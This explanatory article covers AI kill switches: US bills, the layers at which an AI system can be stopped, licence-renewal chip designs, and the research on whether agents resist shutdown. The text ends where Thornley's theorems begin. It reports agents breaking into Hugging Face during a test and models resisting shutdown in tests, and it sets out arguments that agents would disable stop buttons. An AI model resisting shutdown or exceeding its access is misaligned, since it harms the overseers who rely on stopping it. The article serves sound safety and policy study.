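# Stop mechanisms for powerful AI systems: should the law require them, and should their design be public?

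## What is an AI stop mechanism, and which parts of it can be open?

An AI stop mechanism is any technical means by which people can slow, suspend or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Newspapers and politicians usually call it a "kill switch". People disagree about whether the law should require developers to build such mechanisms and whether their design should be public. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the United States Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", in the words of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

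DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes an AI kill switch as disabling or throttling a number of technical processes. Different companies control these processes, and halting one can leave the others running. Powerful AI systems also have no single off switch because they run across many computers at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains.

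### The parts of an AI system

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a cluster of specialised chips repeatedly runs the model on large amounts of data, measures how far its output falls from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training so that they can resume an interrupted run. Inference means using a trained model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can do this.

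Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet. The customer sends a request and receives an answer but never possesses the model. *Structured access* (2022) explains that this lets the developer monitor how people use the model, limit how often each person queries it, and block those who break the rules.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out tasks of several steps and interacts with its surroundings, for instance by creating files, acting on the web or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The model is only one part of an agent. When a model "sends an email", it produces text requesting that the email be sent, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) bases much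 of its legal analysis on this distinction between the model's text and the program's action. The program's access depends on credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service. Text in which a model refuses to shut down therefore has no effect unless a program executes it, and people can halt that program by conventional means, such as cancelling a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

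### Where a system can be stopped

Suppose a developer runs one model in three data centres and sells access to thousands of customers. One customer, a furniture retailer, has built a purchasing agent on the model. The agent's program runs on the retailer's machine, calls the model for each decision, and holds credentials for the retailer's email and supplier accounts. So far the agent has placed two orders, scheduled a nightly stock check, and started a second agent to chase late deliveries. The developer is also training its next model in a fourth building. The table shows the effect of acting at each of seven layers.

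| Layer | Who controls it | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling: a cap on requests or computing power | Developer | Rapid action by the retailer's agents | The same agents, more slowly |
| Revoking a user's access | Developer | All answers from the model to the retailer | The model for everyone else; the retailer's program and its nightly job |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | Retailer, and the services that accept the credentials | New actions by that agent in email and supplier accounts | The model; the program; the second agent, if it has credentials of its own |
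| Ending inference | Developer, at all three sites | Answers to every customer | Customers' programs; instructions already sent; the training run |
| Ending a training run | Developer, or the operator of the fourth building | Work on the next model | The current model; saved copies of the half-trained one |
| Cutting power to one data centre | Data-centre operator or electricity company | All computing in that building | The other sites; the retailer's machine; weights on disk |
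| Erasing weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Any restart from the erased copies | Copies elsewhere; a model already loaded into a server's memory |

The two orders remain in all seven cases. The suppliers have accepted them, and someone has to cancel them one at a time.

Companies already routinely throttle and remove users. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with hosted models, lists restrictions on users, request frequency, capabilities and kinds of use, with full shutdown as the last resort. It recommends combining them so that a response harms as few other customers as possible. *Beyond Training* (2026) found partial versions of this graduated approach in four vendors' public documents; Anthropic's usage policy, for example, goes from throttling to suspension to termination. A developer can target these measures only as precisely as it can tell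 its customers apart. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not sort users by nationality and, as Perez recounts, withdrew both models from everyone. It still had the weights, and on July 1 it restored the public model worldwide.

Credentials are harder to deal with, because agents pass authority on. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs. According to Axios, an operator can use it against a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The company claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Whether the product can also revoke authority the agent has already passed on is a separate question. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation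 that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's access token and sees the local program exit. All three observations are correct, but the task still goes ahead because a remote queue had accepted a message before the cancellation and another machine acts on it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes cascading revocation, in which cancelling a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. That would stop the retailer's second agent if its credentials descend from the first agent's. It might not stop work that an outside service has already accepted and can finish without checking the credential again. To stop such work, Zhu and Wang add a block at the service where the action would take effect. In their tests, an already scheduled action went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired its authority at the source, but was refused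 when they also installed the block. The tests were few and involved no live provider. The method also needs the outside service to cooperate. If the service offers no way to inspect or block pending work, the result is "indeterminate" and nobody can certify the stop.

Ending inference is the layer most people probably imagine when they hear "kill switch". The developer must do it at all three sites, and it also cuts off every customer who has done nothing wrong. The retailer's program keeps running and may retry, and if the retailer has set up another company's model as a fallback, the agent resumes its work there. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, warns that stopping an agent can even trigger further activity. It proposes a shutdown controller that works from a record of everything the agent has started. The controller cancels running and pending tasks, disables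 schedules and revokes access, and agents cannot alter the record or the controls. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well. Even with a complete record, it cannot reach effects on other organisations' systems.

Halting training and halting inference address different dangers. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat them as separate capacities, along with a third for post-training, the further adjustment of a model after its main training run. They note that if a dangerous model already exists, measures aimed at training matter less and governments would have to concentrate on inference.

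Cutting the power is the crudest layer, and how well it works depends on where the system is running. Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a system confined to data centres is technically fairly simple. They doubt whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers, and the options they list for research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI already runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Perez adds that a power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators need. A less drastic option at nearly the same layer is a chip that needs a valid licence to run, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024. According to Axios, the centre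 says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against determined attempts to circumvent them. Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025 and rated the readiness of hardware controls of this general kind as "low".

Erasing a model's weights may not be enough to stop it. A server that has loaded the model into memory keeps answering after someone deletes the file from the disk, so the developer also has to end inference. The erasure is permanent only if it reaches every copy, including backups. It also destroys evidence, which may be partly why the AI Kill Switch Act would have companies preserve the weights after an emergency order, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports.

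### Override, shutdown and self-destruct

An override is a human command that replaces the system's chosen action and leaves the system running. If the retailer's agent is about to order 4,000 chairs and a manager changes the figure to 400, the manager has overridden it. A shutdown stops the agent or the model behind it. Legal texts often mention both together. The European Union's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system "or interrupt" it. To override a decision, someone must understand it in time to correct it, but a person can order a shutdown on no more than a well-founded suspicion.

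A self-destruct mechanism disables or erases an AI system without a human command when a set condition is met, for instance when the agent's spending passes a limit or a monitoring program loses contact with it. Despite the name, it need not destroy anything permanently. After an OpenAI test went wrong in July 2026 and its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI put in place a procedure that is close to a self-destruct mechanism, but people still carry out the pause. An AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous-looking behaviour, and staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Axios reports that the company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would need no human command.

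### Why a successor may escape its predecessor's controls

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design or train more capable successors with little or no human input. Each successor may then be better at producing the next. Barnett and colleagues describe such a feedback loop, in which systems that can automate AI research rapidly increase AI capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Perez also examines, lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as a possible source of loss of control. Loss of control means that a system pursues aims its developer did not intend and people cannot readily correct it.

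A successor model is a new set of weights, and most stop mechanisms are outside the weights. Rate limits apply to customer accounts, credentials are issued to particular programs, and a shutdown controller covers the systems on its list. Suppose the developer's current model writes the training code for the next one and starts the run in the fourth building. Stopping inference on the current model doesn't stop that run, which is a separate job on separate chips. When the run finishes, somebody must add the new model to the controller's list and set its limits and permissions. If the current model also wrote the software that launches the new one, that step may happen without human review, or not at all. Training may have made the old model inclined to accept correction, but that inclination is in the old weights, and a new training run might not reproduce it.

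The lower layers carry over more easily to new models. A power cut or an expired chip licence halts any model, old or new, running on the affected machines, but not a successor that has moved to other machines.

### Three things that can be open

"Open" in this debate can refer to a specification, to source code or to weights. A published specification describes how a mechanism must behave, including what a stop command looks like, who may send it and what reply must follow, so that different companies can build compatible versions. Parts of such a specification already exist in the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and includes an operation for cancelling tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the protocol is an open standard. But even a fully public specification can guarantee less than a reader might assume. Zhu and Wang point out that the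 protocol's cancellation operation is a request for cooperation and does not prove that the underlying work has ended.

Source code is the text of the program that carries out the stop. If the developer published the code for its shutdown controller, an outside engineer could check whether a stop command disables the nightly stock check or only closes the agent's window. The developer could still keep secret the keys that authorise a command.

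Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing a description of how to stop it, because the weights are the model itself. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download (*The End of the Foundation Model Era*, 2026). A person who runs such an open-weight model at home takes the developer's place in the table above. The developer can no longer throttle that copy or end its inference, and has no practical way to recall it.

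A person can support one kind of openness without supporting the others. A legislator who wants every company to obey the same stop command needs a public specification, but can still want the code and weights kept private. A security researcher might ask to inspect the controller's code but oppose any release of weights, because the controller cannot control a downloaded copy. A company can release its weights without disclosing how the stop mechanism for its hosted service works.

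## How would an automatic self-destruct mechanism work?

An automatic self-destruct mechanism can follow one of two basic designs. In a stop-on-command design, the system runs until it receives a stop signal, and the mechanism is automatic if a monitoring program, rather than a person, sends that signal. In a permission-renewal design, the system must keep receiving permission to run, and it stops when the latest permission expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle a train driver must hold down to keep the train moving.

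If someone cuts the line between the operator and the machine, a stop-on-command system keeps running because the signal cannot reach it, while a permission-renewal system halts once its current permission runs out, even if nothing was wrong with it. Permission renewal therefore guards better against a system that nobody can reach, but it can cause accidental stops.

### Programs that stop by default

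The permission-renewal design for software agents is modeled on apoptosis, the process by which cells in the body self-destruct. Cells carry a self-destruct sequence that stays off only while they receive "stay alive" signals. When the signals stop, the cell shrinks and breaks into fragments that other cells clear away. Sterritt and Hinchey applied the idea to self-managing computer systems in *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, and researchers now call the approach apoptotic computing, or programmed death by default.

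The early work concerned agents, programs that travel between computers to do a job, and the danger was often just that the job was out of date. In one case researchers describe, network operators retired a computer and gave its name to a new one a few years later. The new computer began receiving e-mail, much of it three years old, that relays elsewhere on the internet had been holding for the old one. An agent delayed in the same way could arrive with valid credentials and install an obsolete upgrade across a network. If its permission had expired in the meantime, it would do nothing, even if everyone had forgotten about it.

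NASA had a more demanding use for the idea. It was studying swarms of 1,000 very small spacecraft that would survey the asteroid belt. A "ruler" craft would send permission to the workers. If a worker disrupted the others and could not repair itself, the ruler would withdraw permission and assign a replacement. Sterritt's *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* proposes self-destruction as the ultimate form of self-protection for such systems. A NASA technology-transfer notice, *Autonomic and Apoptotic Highly Distributed System*, lists a self-destruct mechanism for software agents and spacecraft and suggests uses on Earth, including cloud computing.

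Researchers distinguish "strong" apoptosis, in which a program ends when it stops receiving a "stay alive" signal, from "weak" apoptosis, in which it ends when it receives an explicit stop signal. They prefer the strong form because an attacker may block a stop signal, and a machine that can learn might learn to ignore one. They also concede that an attacker who blocks the "stay alive" signal can shut down agents that are working properly.

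### Which events should trigger a stop?

Expiry could trigger self-destruction, and so could a specific act by the system. In July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a kill switch that "must be activated" when a system hacks into another computer or copies itself (*Senate Hearing 118-108*).

The spoken sentence leaves open who or what would activate the switch. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) is more specific. It adopts a "termination obligation" from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. Under this obligation, providers must build a "demonstrably effective" way to end a system's operation and must use it when they detect certain conditions, such as self-replication. The obligation also covers copies of the system and any active programs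 the system has created. The written testimony treats breaking into other computers as a reason to withdraw a product from the market, but does not list it as a condition for termination.

Russell proposed a legal duty for companies to activate the switch. A company could meet that duty with an automatic mechanism or by keeping an engineer on call to do it manually. Press descriptions of a switch that triggers itself go further than what he said.

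Both triggers depend on detection. A developer that serves customers from three data centres routinely copies its own model, so a monitor has to separate authorised copies from unauthorised ones. Security researchers ask models to break into test computers, so the monitor also has to detect when a model goes beyond the test, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. A higher detection threshold will stop less legitimate work but miss more real break-ins.

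A developer can combine event triggers with permission renewal. When the monitor detects a break-in, it immediately sends a stop signal and withholds the next permission. The signal stops the system within seconds, but if it doesn't arrive, the system still stops when its current permission expires. This protects only against a lost signal, because the monitor will keep renewing permission if it doesn't detect the break-in.

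### Chips that need a current licence

Anyone who copies an agent's program can delete a permission check written into it. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the check into the chips. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggest processors that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep operating, an idea they credit to another physicist, Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut down every dependent system by ending the supply. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to laboratory bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, which die if they escape.

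Their version relies on hardware that engineers can mathematically prove will comply, and they list it among the challenges for future research. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, aimed for a design that manufacturers could deliver sooner. It uses firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. A regulator issues a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed amount of work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in just under seven days.

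The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If the signature is valid and the chip has not used the licence before, the chip adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and the chip halts at zero unless it finds another licence. Petrie estimated that existing chips with common security features could support this within a year through a firmware update. He also warned that an attacker with physical access could tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism.

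His later design makes physical tampering harder. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small "security blocks" through the chip and gives each one control of some function that the chip cannot do without. A block goes through these steps:

1. It starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to the authority that grants permission.
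3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the function it controls.

The random number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip such as Nvidia's H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie chose permission renewal because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that may be shielded and disconnected from the internet. He bases his case on an analysis of possible attacks, not on tests of a manufactured chip.

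Designers choose separately what happens when a chip's licence expires. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an unlicensed chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licence renewal as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could press after the chips are in use.

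### How often would it stop by accident?

The trade-off between a fast stop and accidental stops comes down to simple arithmetic. The figures here are an illustration and not measurements of any real system. Suppose a system must renew its permission every L hours, and each renewal fails by accident with probability q. After the authority withdraws permission, the system runs for at most L more hours. A year has 8,760 hours and so 8,760 / L renewals, which gives an expected

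8,760 × q / L

false stops a year, assuming that the operator restarts the system soon after each one.

Let q be 0.001, or one failure in a thousand. With daily renewal, L is 24 and the system has 0.365 false stops a year, or about one every three years. Hourly renewal cuts the longest possible delay by a factor of 24 but raises the number of false stops by the same factor, to 8.76 a year.

A backup channel makes false stops much rarer. If the system can obtain its permission over either of two routes, and they fail independently, both fail together with probability q², or one in a million. Hourly renewal then causes a false stop about once in 114 years. But independence is a strong assumption. The last column of the table shows the result if a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as an outage at the office that signs the licences.

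| Renewal period = longest run after withdrawal | False stops a year, one channel | Two independent channels | Two channels, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.76 | 0.00876 | 0.88 |
| 24 hours | 0.365 | 0.000365 | 0.037 |
| 168 hours (one week) | 0.052 | 0.000052 | 0.0053 |

For hourly renewal, the shared cause raises the rate from once in 114 years back to almost once a year. A third or fourth channel would barely help, because the shared outage would disable it too. The operator would do better to remove the shared cause, for instance by keeping a second signing office at another site.

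The rates also apply to each machine separately. If 1,000 machines each renew daily over a single channel and fail independently, their operator should expect 365 false stops a year, or one a day. If they all work on one training run, each stop may interrupt the whole run. Two independent channels per machine would cut the total to 0.365 false stops a year.

Petrie proposes backups of this kind, including satellite links and storage devices that people carry to the site. The chip checks the signature, not the route, so an extra route doesn't create another authority that could grant permission. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection. By the arithmetic above, these longer licences would make the stop slower.

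Spare licences have a similar drawback. In the 2024 design, Petrie would let a chip store several licences so that a late delivery does not interrupt its work. A chip with three spares can run for up to four periods after the regulator stops issuing new ones, so daily licences would allow four days instead of one. Owners who expected a halt could stockpile licences. To counter this, Petrie would make chips prove that they have used their old licences before the regulator grants more. Stored licences also weaken any claim that the authority can stop a system within L hours, and any legal time limit would have to account for them.

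### Lost evidence and copies out of reach

A false stop does less harm if the mechanism pauses the chip when a licence expires than if it erases the model's weights. A paused chip can resume when a new licence arrives, but erased weights are lost unless somebody has kept another copy. At 0.365 false stops a year, a mechanism that erased the weights would destroy a working model about every three years. Erasing the weights after an emergency order would also destroy evidence and conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve them.

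If a developer stores a model's weights in encrypted form, a self-destruct mechanism could delete the local key instead of the weights. Nobody could then read the file without a second key, which could be kept elsewhere for investigators. Tamper-resistant devices already delete their keys when they detect an intrusion, and Tegmark and Omohundro recommend this technique, known as zeroisation. They also consider fuses that would physically disable the hardware, but acknowledge that an attacker could set these off to put a system out of service.

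Copies are harder to stop. Russell's termination obligation extends to copies and derived programs, but a provider can end only the ones it can find and reach. The permission check is ordinary software around the weights, so a thief can run stolen weights with different software, although some researchers are trying to train weights that resist misuse. A licensed chip would halt even a stolen copy.

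That protection covers only the licensed chips. Weights copied to older hardware keep working unless its owners install the new firmware. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Governments would find it easier to persuade a large cloud company that continues to need chips than to persuade a smuggler.

### Nvidia's objection to kill switches in chips

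Nvidia, whose processors run much of the world's AI, rejects kill switches in hardware. It made its statement in early August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, though that doesn't make its technical argument wrong.

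Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in means of disabling chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia points out that its processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. It calls kill switches single points of failure and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government project that combined encryption with a backdoor for the authorities. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and users did not trust it.

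Nvidia objects to controls that can disable a processor remotely "without user knowledge and consent". Offline licensing differs because owners know about the mechanism and request the licences themselves, and the regulator cannot reach the chip remotely. Petrie argues that owners would probably prefer this to giving regulators remote access. Unlike the Clipper chip, which let officials read private messages, a licence only allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. Medical scanners are a good reason to limit licensing to the chips that large AI data centres use. Petrie also notes that Nvidia itself restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors in 2021, which he thinks was probably harder to engineer than a simple licence check.

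Nvidia's objection about single points of failure is harder to answer. Petrie removes the weakness from the chip by using thousands of separate blocks and storing no secrets on it, but the keys that sign licences are still valuable targets. A thief with those keys could license any chip indefinitely. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips that depended on them would stop permanently. Petrie would protect against these attacks by keeping backups in different places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together.

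Joint signing makes theft harder but renewal less reliable, since an outage or a dispute among the signatories can hold up a licence. A rule that accepts any two of three signatures would still work if one signatory were unavailable. Even so, a country that licensed its data centres this way would have to defend the signing system as critical infrastructure.

### What US chip-security legislation would require

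The chip bill closest to becoming US law would have chips tracked but not disabled. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill aims to stop the smuggling of advanced processors, mainly to China. Manufacturers would have to track their chips' locations and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained any of the chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

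In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even these requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tool to verify chips' locations. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

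On December 3, 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Requiring chips to be licensed would take a further law, which Foster told MIT Technology Review he will propose in 2027. Infobae reports that his proposal would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online.

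## Would a self-improving system leave its stop mechanism working?

A stop mechanism is of little use if the system can disable it or build a successor without one. Researchers have proved that certain kinds of agent would leave the mechanism working. The proofs depend on assumptions about the agent's goals and how well people use the switch, and several of these assumptions are less likely to hold if the system improves itself. In this literature, "wants" and "prefers" refer to what a system reliably chooses and don't imply that it has feelings.

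### Why almost any goal favours staying on

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that values only winning at chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that always picks the action leading to the most wins has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if it has no survival instinct. Russell makes the same point about fetching coffee ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), and the argument applies to almost any other goal.

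According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent that understands what its shutdown switch does will look for ways to make a successful shutdown less likely. So programmers can't ensure that the switch keeps working just by adding a routine that shuts the agent down when someone presses it.

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described the cooperative alternative, called corrigibility. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes their four requirements in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' control "as the system evolves". Much of the later formal work covers only the first requirement, but a self-improving system would also need to meet the fourth.

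The chess robot answers the objection that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programs it to value its own survival. Thorstad raises a better objection. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting. Showing that survival helps with one goal therefore does not show that it helps with all of them together. He adds that a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would also defeat many of an agent's goals, which would give it a reason to accept shutdown before that happened. This second point is weaker for the smaller harms that a law on stop mechanisms must also cover, since a purchasing agent, for example, could bankrupt a supplier without setting back any of its own goals.

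Other researchers have tried to show mathematically that resistance is likely. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that, under most rearrangements of an agent's values, the agent tends to do best by avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most rearrangements reveals little about how an agent with particular values will behave.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained agent in a new situation. It can shut down and collect a reward once, or go to a state that it can revisit and collect a reward there repeatedly. Whenever the learned rewards make shutting down the best choice, swapping the two rewards would make it no longer the best, provided that the agent gives enough weight to the future. Because the agent met neither state in training, Krakovna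 and Kramar treat the original and swapped rewards as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is at least one half, and it rises with each additional state that the agent can revisit.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two sets are equally likely. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it never encountered one in training. Similarly, a model trained on a wide range of shutdown requests would probably obey an unfamiliar one. The theorem therefore gives developers a reason to include such requests in training, but it does not predict what a well-trained system will do. Some current models have resisted shutdown in some artificial tests, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show how systems would behave when a catastrophe was at stake.

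### The off-switch game

One way to counteract an agent's tendency to resist shutdown is to make it unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

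Let U be the value of the action to the human, and give switching off a value of 0. The robot does not know U and has only probabilities for it. Acting at once is worth the average value, E[U]. Without the human's help, the robot can therefore get the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's gain from leaving the decision to the human is

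E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as the average of either one. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks U could turn out either positive or negative.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, which gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot gains 2 by keeping its off switch, even though it was 90% confident the action was good.

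Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 7, only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and waiting is worth only 3.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such random stops to lightning. The stops carry no information about U, so the robot has no reason to allow them.

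The table repeats the calculation for robots with different levels of confidence that the action is good. The last column gives the rate of human error above which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Gain from waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.46 |
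| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of what a human wants gains nothing by deferring to that human, and does worse by deferring if the human can make mistakes. They accept that a robot sometimes should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

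A constant error rate is a simplification. In their own model, people err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human reverses the robot's best guess. The σ² term grows as the robot becomes less certain and as the human's decisions follow U more closely. The |μ| term is the loss the robot would expect if those reversals were random.

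Developers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't choose a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that greater uncertainty reduced the robot's value more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Their result is also limited to a single decision in which the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U in another way, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on where the agent gets its information and on whether its confidence is justified. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes one restriction by solving the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

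A larger limitation is that the robot in the game already aims at the human's good, while Omohundro's chess robot does not. The chess robot may be quite unsure which move will win, but it learns nothing about chess from a human's disapproval.

### Learners that people interrupt

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Because it rains half the time, the robot gets less reward for going outside than its designers intended, and it learns to stay indoors. A robot could learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

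In a numerical example, an agent has two routines, worth 2 and 1.8 in total. People interrupt only the better routine. Once the interruptions take effect at least half the time, they reduce its value to below 1.75. An agent that counts the interruptions as part of the task therefore switches to the poorer routine, where nobody interrupts it.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning updates its estimate as if the agent will take the best action next, even if a human then forces it to do something else. Sarsa uses the action that the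 agent actually takes, so forced stops lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action chosen as though there had been no interruption.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can reach each state from every other, and that it never stops exploring. It also assumes that the designers have specified the right rewards. The button has to be unreliable at first, because constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring. The probability that a press takes effect approaches 1 only over time. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning, so it doesn't cover how an agent will behave after any particular amount of training.

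"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves a weaker result than its Q-learning one for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run that agent. The paper leaves open whether every learning method can be made safe to interrupt, and gives policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, as an example of the uncertainty. Developers commonly use methods of that kind when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the proof for Q-learning offers little assurance about those models.

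### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) looks for conditions under which any agent, however it learned, would interfere with its shutdown button. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why such an agent is difficult to build.

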